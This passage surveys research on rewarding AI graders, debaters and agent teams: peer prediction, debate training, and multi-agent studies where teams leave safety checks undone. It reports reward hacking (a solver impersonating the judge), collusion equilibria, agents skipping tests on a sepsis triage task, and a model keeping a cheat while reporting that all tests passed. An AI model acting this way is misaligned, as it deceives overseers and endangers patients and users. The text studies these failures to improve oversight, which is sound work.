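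Evidence from people gives some support to this approach. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier system, which gave students a constant reward except when it checked their grading, worked well in a large class over three years. They describe the evidence on peer prediction as mixed, because participants reported truthfully in several studies but colluded on uninformative reports in another.

Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks too wasteful at the scale needed. Larger bonuses reduce the number of checks needed, and a developer can increase a training reward freely, but infrequent bonuses are harder to learn from. If the developer checks a tenth as many items and makes the bonus ten times as large, the average incentive stays the same but the variance of the reward rises about tenfold, so a learning grader needs roughly ten times as many items to detect the benefit of careful work.

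Rare faults also make random checks less effective. If 99% of the work is good, the average bonus for careful grading falls to 0.013 again. The developer could restore the stronger incentive by checking the graders on planted items with known answers, half of them faulty. This works only if graders cannot recognise the planted items without grading them carefully.

A hierarchy might let a small number of checks motivate many graders. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and others in which trusted evaluators check only the graders at the top of a tree, and graders in each lower layer are rewarded by comparison with those above them. The checks give the top graders a reason to work carefully, so the next layer is compared with careful graders and has a reason to work too, and so on down the tree.

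### Graders that learn from their rewards

An equilibrium with the highest reward is useful only if agents learn to reach it. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) study two graders who judge a long series of items. For each item, a grader can report what it observed, report the opposite, always say "good" or always say "bad". It gains 1 point if its report matches its partner's report on the same item, and loses 1 point if its report matches the partner's report on the previous item.

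Learners that have no regret about any fixed choice may still report untruthfully, just as sellers with no such regret may still charge high prices. Feng and colleagues show that two such learners can follow a prearranged sequence of reports that ignores what they observe.

They prove a better result for learners that use a fixed rule based on the total each option would have earned so far. The rule must favour options with higher totals and almost always choose an option once its lead is large enough. With probability one, two such learners eventually either both report truthfully or both report the opposite. A developer who knows whether good or bad work is more common can tell which has happened.

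The proof relies on the scoring rule keeping the running total for always saying "good" between −1 and 1. A grader that does this gains 1 each time its partner says "good" but loses 1 on the next item for the same report, so the two cancel out. The totals for truthful and reversed reports are opposites, so at any point at least one of them is zero or higher. Eventually both graders build up a lead for the same strategy, either truthful or reversed reporting, and each then gives the other more reason to continue with it.

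This theorem assumes that observing quality takes no effort, so it does not show that learners will escape an idle equilibrium. Suppose the effort reduced a grader's reward by 0.08 per item and its partner was still choosing among the four options at random. The rewards from truthful and reversed partners would cancel out, so careful grading would lose 0.08 per item on average, while always saying "good" would stay near zero. A learner could therefore stop grading carefully before its partner started. An idle grader also couldn't calculate the reward for a truthful report, because it wouldn't know what it would have observed.

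### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers, which rarely match word for word. A separate "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer to read. The participant whose answer the expert reads earns

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

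If reading an answer raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, its author earns 1.10. If the estimate instead falls from 20% to 10%, the author loses 0.69. Honest answers should earn more because they contain information about the question that also helps predict what others will say.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when that model had seven billion parameters.

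Before training began, the researchers collected the answers for it from four copies of a model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if all the participants kept adapting to one another. The scores favoured deception when the expert had seven billion parameters and at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a participant still generally scored higher by answering honestly, whatever the others did.

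A smaller expert may work better because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads. But when a capable judge was available, the judge identified correct answers better than peer prediction did. Peer prediction's results also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and negative for general knowledge.

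Qiu and colleagues tested deception but did not test low effort or penalise longer answers. Their scoring rule could also reward participants who all give the same unlikely answer without working on the question. A fixed expert would assign that answer a low probability at first but could assign it a high one after reading one copy, so all the participants might score well. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future research.

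### Why opposed rewards discourage joint idleness

In debate, agents earn rewards by beating each other instead of by agreeing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to take turns making short statements before a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so they cannot both gain by ignoring each other's mistakes.

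In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", two agents competed to convince a classifier that was shown only a few pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Effort changes the argument because the total reward is fixed, but both debaters can reduce their effort. Suppose a win is worth 1 and checking the facts takes effort equivalent to 0.08. Two debaters who make the same choice each win half the time, while one who checks alone wins 90% of the time. Each nets 0.42 if both check and 0.50 if neither does, so both would gain by skipping the check, as any rivals for a fixed pool would gain by all doing less. But a debater who checks alone nets 0.82, so it is hard for both to keep skipping it.

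The table compares this debate with the grading schemes, using a cost of 0.08 throughout. The spot checks cover 25% of items, and the bonus is twice Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. The table omits the fixed pay.

| Reward | Both work | Neither works | One works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Corrected agreement, idle graders always say "good" | 0.24 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Corrected agreement, idle graders share a shortcut | 0.24 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
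| Spot checks | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Debate | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Spot checks and debate are the only arrangements in which an agent gains by working while the other is idle. Debate doesn't require a trusted evaluation of every checked item, but it needs a judge who can recognise better arguments. It also stops working if the effort of checking subtracts more than 0.40 from a debater's reward, because checking raises the debater's chance of winning by only 40 percentage points.

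Debaters could learn mutual restraint if they met repeatedly and remembered earlier debates. In the example, idleness could last if each debater valued the next debate at least 80% as much as the current one. If effort instead reduces a debater's payoff by 0.30, this threshold falls to 25%, because the debaters benefit more from both staying idle and gain less by working against an idle opponent. Training debates usually stand alone, so debaters have no chance to retaliate later.

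The theory of debate also accounts for limited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater's payoff is the probability that a verifier accepts its claim, and the other's is 1 minus that probability. If a suitable protocol exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer can win with high probability within a set computing budget, whatever its opponent does. The budget is then large enough, but a debater may not use it. If each step carries a penalty, using the budget is worthwhile only if the higher chance of winning outweighs the penalties.

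### What trained debaters learned

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates helped a judge reach correct verdicts. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, so one side often had to defend a wrong answer. In a newer experiment, one agent solves a problem and another criticises the solution, which is closer to how AI agents might check real work.

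In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic on competition mathematics. A weaker model judged each solution by voting on it eight times. The solver received the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic received 1 − r. The comparison system used the same judge but had no critic.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
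|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, accuracy later fell as the solver learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point improvement, because a developer without correct answers could not tell when to stop training.

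The critic did not become idle. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, conceding usually earned it little reward. It learned to point out skipped steps and to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problem. An opposed reward can therefore discourage honest agreement as well as lazy agreement.

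Too much arguing was a larger problem than too little. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer replies. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50 to 150 words and penalised replies that exceeded them. This made training stable but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

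This experiment doesn't test whether debaters hold back when effort is penalized. The critic faced no length penalty for its private reasoning or for replies within the limit, so it gained nothing by doing less. The training method would also make it hard for debaters to learn to hold back together. It sampled several critiques of the same solution, so a critique that won more votes had an advantage over weaker ones. That comparison didn't reward the critic for making the debate easier for both sides.

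Early variants that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone, and neither did variants with a critic that never learned. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Draws might have failed to help because they offered both sides a safe result without much arguing, but Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate improved verdicts on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made little difference. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, however, a rebuttal by the solver helped when the judge was especially weak. Extra rounds may therefore be worth running only for some judges.

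Designing rewards to follow the theory's assumptions may not be enough to align incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with such rewards in a debate-like game between provers and an estimator, and they describe a case of misaligned incentives.

### Rewarding the critic for the right verdict

A developer who has some correct answers could reward the critic for accuracy instead of opposition. Kenton and colleagues tested two such rewards on solutions from a solver that did not learn. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly.

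In the second version, the critic and the judge both succeed when the verdict is right, so the critic has no incentive to mislead the judge. The slow progress looks more like a credit-assignment failure. A good critique gets no extra reward if the judge ignores it, and the judge's votes also vary for reasons unrelated to the critique. Rewarding the critic for its own verdict gives it a less noisy signal, as spot checks do for graders.

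Opposed rewards also weaken the critic's incentive to look for faults as the solver improves. Suppose a careful search raises the critic's chance of winning by 40 percentage points when a solution is wrong but does nothing when it is right. If half of the solutions are wrong, the search gains 0.20 on average. If only 10% are wrong, it gains 0.04, which is too little to offset an effort penalty of 0.08. The critic may then do better with a low-effort objection that sometimes fools the judge. Adding solutions with known faults would make searching worthwhile again, and the developer could reward the critic for its own verdict on those solutions. The developer would need far fewer correct answers than if it checked every debate, though none of these experiments tested the combination.

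## Teams of language models that leave safety checks undone

Developers can reward graders and debaters for finding mistakes, but many teams of AI agents work from instructions alone, and checking the finished product may be nobody's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model.

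The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents worked from 400 labelled patient records, and the researchers tested each finished program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, while the $1,000 limit allows only 14 treatments.

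The team's manager divided the program into eight modules and assigned one to each of eight coders. The coders could edit any file and run the whole program, but they could not message one another.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Programs that missed more cases also cost less, so a team might have accepted a lower safety score to save money. The scores alone therefore don't show low effort, and the evidence of neglect comes from the agents' transcripts.

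### Checks that nobody ran

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any agent noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and whether any agent then tried to fix it. Instead of fixing the problem, an agent could say that someone else should fix it, argue that it didn't need fixing, or say nothing.

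Although nine agents on each team could run the test, Mythos Preview teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did. They also saw the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent that would deal with a danger if it worked alone leaves it unaddressed when it has teammates.

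They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Averaged over the five models, single agents' catch rate was 24.1 percentage points higher than teams'. The difference fell to 18.4 points with testing held constant, to 16.8 with discovery also held constant, and to 3.9 with attempted fixes added. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

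Finding the harm helped only if the agents tried to fix it. According to the estimates, a run in which agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than an otherwise similar run with no testing. A run in which they found the harm but did not try to fix it scored about 8 points lower than one with no testing.

The 84% may not be a causal share, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each program's performance results, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

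### News recommendations and consulting proposals

In the second software task, agents built a program that chose 50 news articles to recommend. The list had to attract at least five million views while keeping misinformation to 5% of the articles. The view target was impossible, because even the 50 most popular articles would have drawn about 4.3 million views, and 72% of those articles were misinformation. A full list could not meet the safety goal either, because only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine.

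Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models but only 3 points for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis, so a team's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another.

Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of this gap. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16% of it, a share that was not statistically significant. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same two tasks, suggests another explanation. Single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed rules against dubious articles, while teams almost always used predictions alone. Coders with narrow assignments may have dropped a safeguard that was not part of any module.

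Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects such as predatory lending. A language model rated the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly below a single agent, Opus 4.7 showed some gaps, and the other models showed smaller ones. These comparisons exclude runs that produced no proposal, up to 124 of 150 single-agent runs in one case. If many of those were refusals, the comparison misses one way in which single agents are more cautious. In Shen and colleagues' study, refusals accounted for about 22% of the gap in ethics scores.

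### Which remedies worked

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of sepsis cases that a team's program caught. The last row gives the effect of replacing the team with a single agent.

| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Written safety specification | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
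| Designated safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Specification and lead | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

One of the eight coders served as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder. Combining these two measures was the most reliable remedy. Mythos Preview gained 84.2 points, which implies that its ordinary teams caught less than 16% of cases. However, a higher score is not always better, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case.

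The specification and the lead seem to work in different ways. Testing, discovery and fixing explain 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made coders more cautious within their own modules. On the news task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points on average, the specification alone added 5.3, and both together added 8.5. A single agent scored 12.4 points higher than the team. On the consulting task, however, an independent ethics lead alone raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's score.

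Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the sepsis gap by giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements closed it reliably, even when the researchers asked reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Shen and colleagues' transcripts suggest why teams leave safety checks undone. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In one run, an agent that had developed a balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

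Reviewers may also be unable to recognise a bad change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect code changes. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect changes, while three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Reviewing agents in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) ran code in only about 8% of their turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Running code so rarely is a serious weakness when a fault appears only when the whole program runs.

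Review can work better when the mistake is in a message that others can read. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers put errors into agents' responses. Teams recovered from up to 96.4% of the errors when agents could challenge one another and had an inspector.

### Why one responsible agent did more than eight

Srinivasan and colleagues also told each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem in any module. This gave the coders much the same duty as the safety lead, but did not close the gap.

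More agents should have made a test more likely. If each of eight coders independently had a 25% chance of running the full test, at least one would do so 90% of the time. If a lack of testing was the problem, either each coder was very unlikely to test, or the coders tended to make the same choice. The second is plausible for copies of one model with similar instructions. Timing may also matter, because a coder that finishes early cannot test a program whose other modules don't exist yet, while a lead responsible for the finished system has a reason to come back and test it at the end.

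Another possibility is that agents busy with their own work don't notice what else needs doing. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which the team needed something that was nobody's job. In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet workdays but only 72% on busy ones. A safety lead doesn't have to notice that the check is missing, because doing the check is already its job.

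Making the manager responsible for every safety concern did not close the gap either. Coders had to report concerns to the manager, but a coder that never tested the program had little to report, and the manager could not edit files. In a further test by Paliskara and colleagues, giving every personal assistant a shared set of house rules improved the teams' results, but teams whose agents could message one another still did worse than a single coordinator.

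Srinivasan and colleagues neither rewarded nor trained the agents in their runs, so the study shows neglect of a shared duty, not an equilibrium that agents learned from rewards. The agents also differ from the lazy reasoner that Zhang and colleagues studied, which became passive through training on a shared outcome. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines a related case, in which agents may fail to help teammates even though their instructions ask for it and helping has almost no downside for them.

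Learning from rewards could still produce similar neglect. Suppose every agent receives 1 if at least one of them runs a check, and running it reduces an agent's own reward by 0.1. In one equilibrium, each agent decides at random whether to run the check, all with the same probability. With two agents, both skip the check 1% of the time. With eight, each runs it only 28% of the time, and all eight skip it 7% of the time. In another equilibrium, one agent always runs the check and the others never do. Naming a safety lead might help learners reach this second equilibrium without changing their rewards, but Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it would.

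### Social loafing in people and models

Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people for more than a century. EBSCO's *Social loafing* defines social loafing as the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and notes that it is common when a group adds its members' contributions together. In rope-pulling experiments in the 1880s, eight people pulled with about the force of four, according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*. Bystander studies found that people were slower and less likely to help in an emergency when more people were present. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that each person feels less responsible and expects someone else to act.

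Loafing can also affect inspection work. Tech.co's *Study* describes an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin in which people looked for defects on circuit boards. It reports that people put in less effort when they think a robot will do what they leave undone.

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, but their results have other explanations. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 agents answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 debating agents produced the equivalent of 1.8 different answers, compared with about 6 when agents reconsidered their own answers without seeing relevant ones from others. Every agent still wrote an answer, so the result shows duplicated work rather than reduced effort. Mixing different models reduced the duplication,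 which could make a panel of checkers more useful.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that named auditors, who existed only in the prompt, would correct their mistakes. Mentioning one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but in the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. With two or more auditors, the prompt also said that they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one dataset then fell from 100% with no auditors to 23% with two, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the false answer. This looks more like conformity than loafing, since the prospect of someone else catching mistakes usually had little effect. However, conformity to a group does not explain GPT-5.4's drop with just one auditor.

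### Correcting a faulty teammate

A team can also fail because its members accept a colleague's bad work. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 decisions that required facts from several colleagues. Depending on the version, one colleague at first did not reply, left out a necessary detail, or gave information about the wrong place, period or measure.

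Wrong information from colleagues caused the largest drops in accuracy for most models. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 98.7% with reliable colleagues to 45.8%, and in more than half of its attempts it never asked for a correction. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 90.7%. When the colleague did not reply at first, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached 97.4%, so it could follow up when information was obviously missing.

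Models may also leave a fault in place after seeing it. Wu and colleagues had leading models take over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models passed 81% of these trials, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of the 56 coding takeovers they failed, the cheat remained in the final code. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that a test contained an error but kept the line of code written to satisfy that test, and reported that all tests passed.

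In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents that had three minutes to make as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen. In some teams, one agent had hidden instructions to break its promises, take over other agents' jobs or leave ingredients in inconvenient places. Teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes for each type of fault. Teams recovered better when the message naming the culprit also described what was wrong, though this was a correlation.

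In teams with a member that misplaced ingredients, telling agents to identify whoever was causing a problem raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. In teams with no faulty member, the same instruction reduced output from 8.0 to 5.0, because agents mistook ordinary delays for failures and interrupted one another. At those rates, the instruction would raise average output only if more than 59% of teams had such a faulty member. A single designated monitor might cause fewer interruptions, but Heo and colleagues did not test one.
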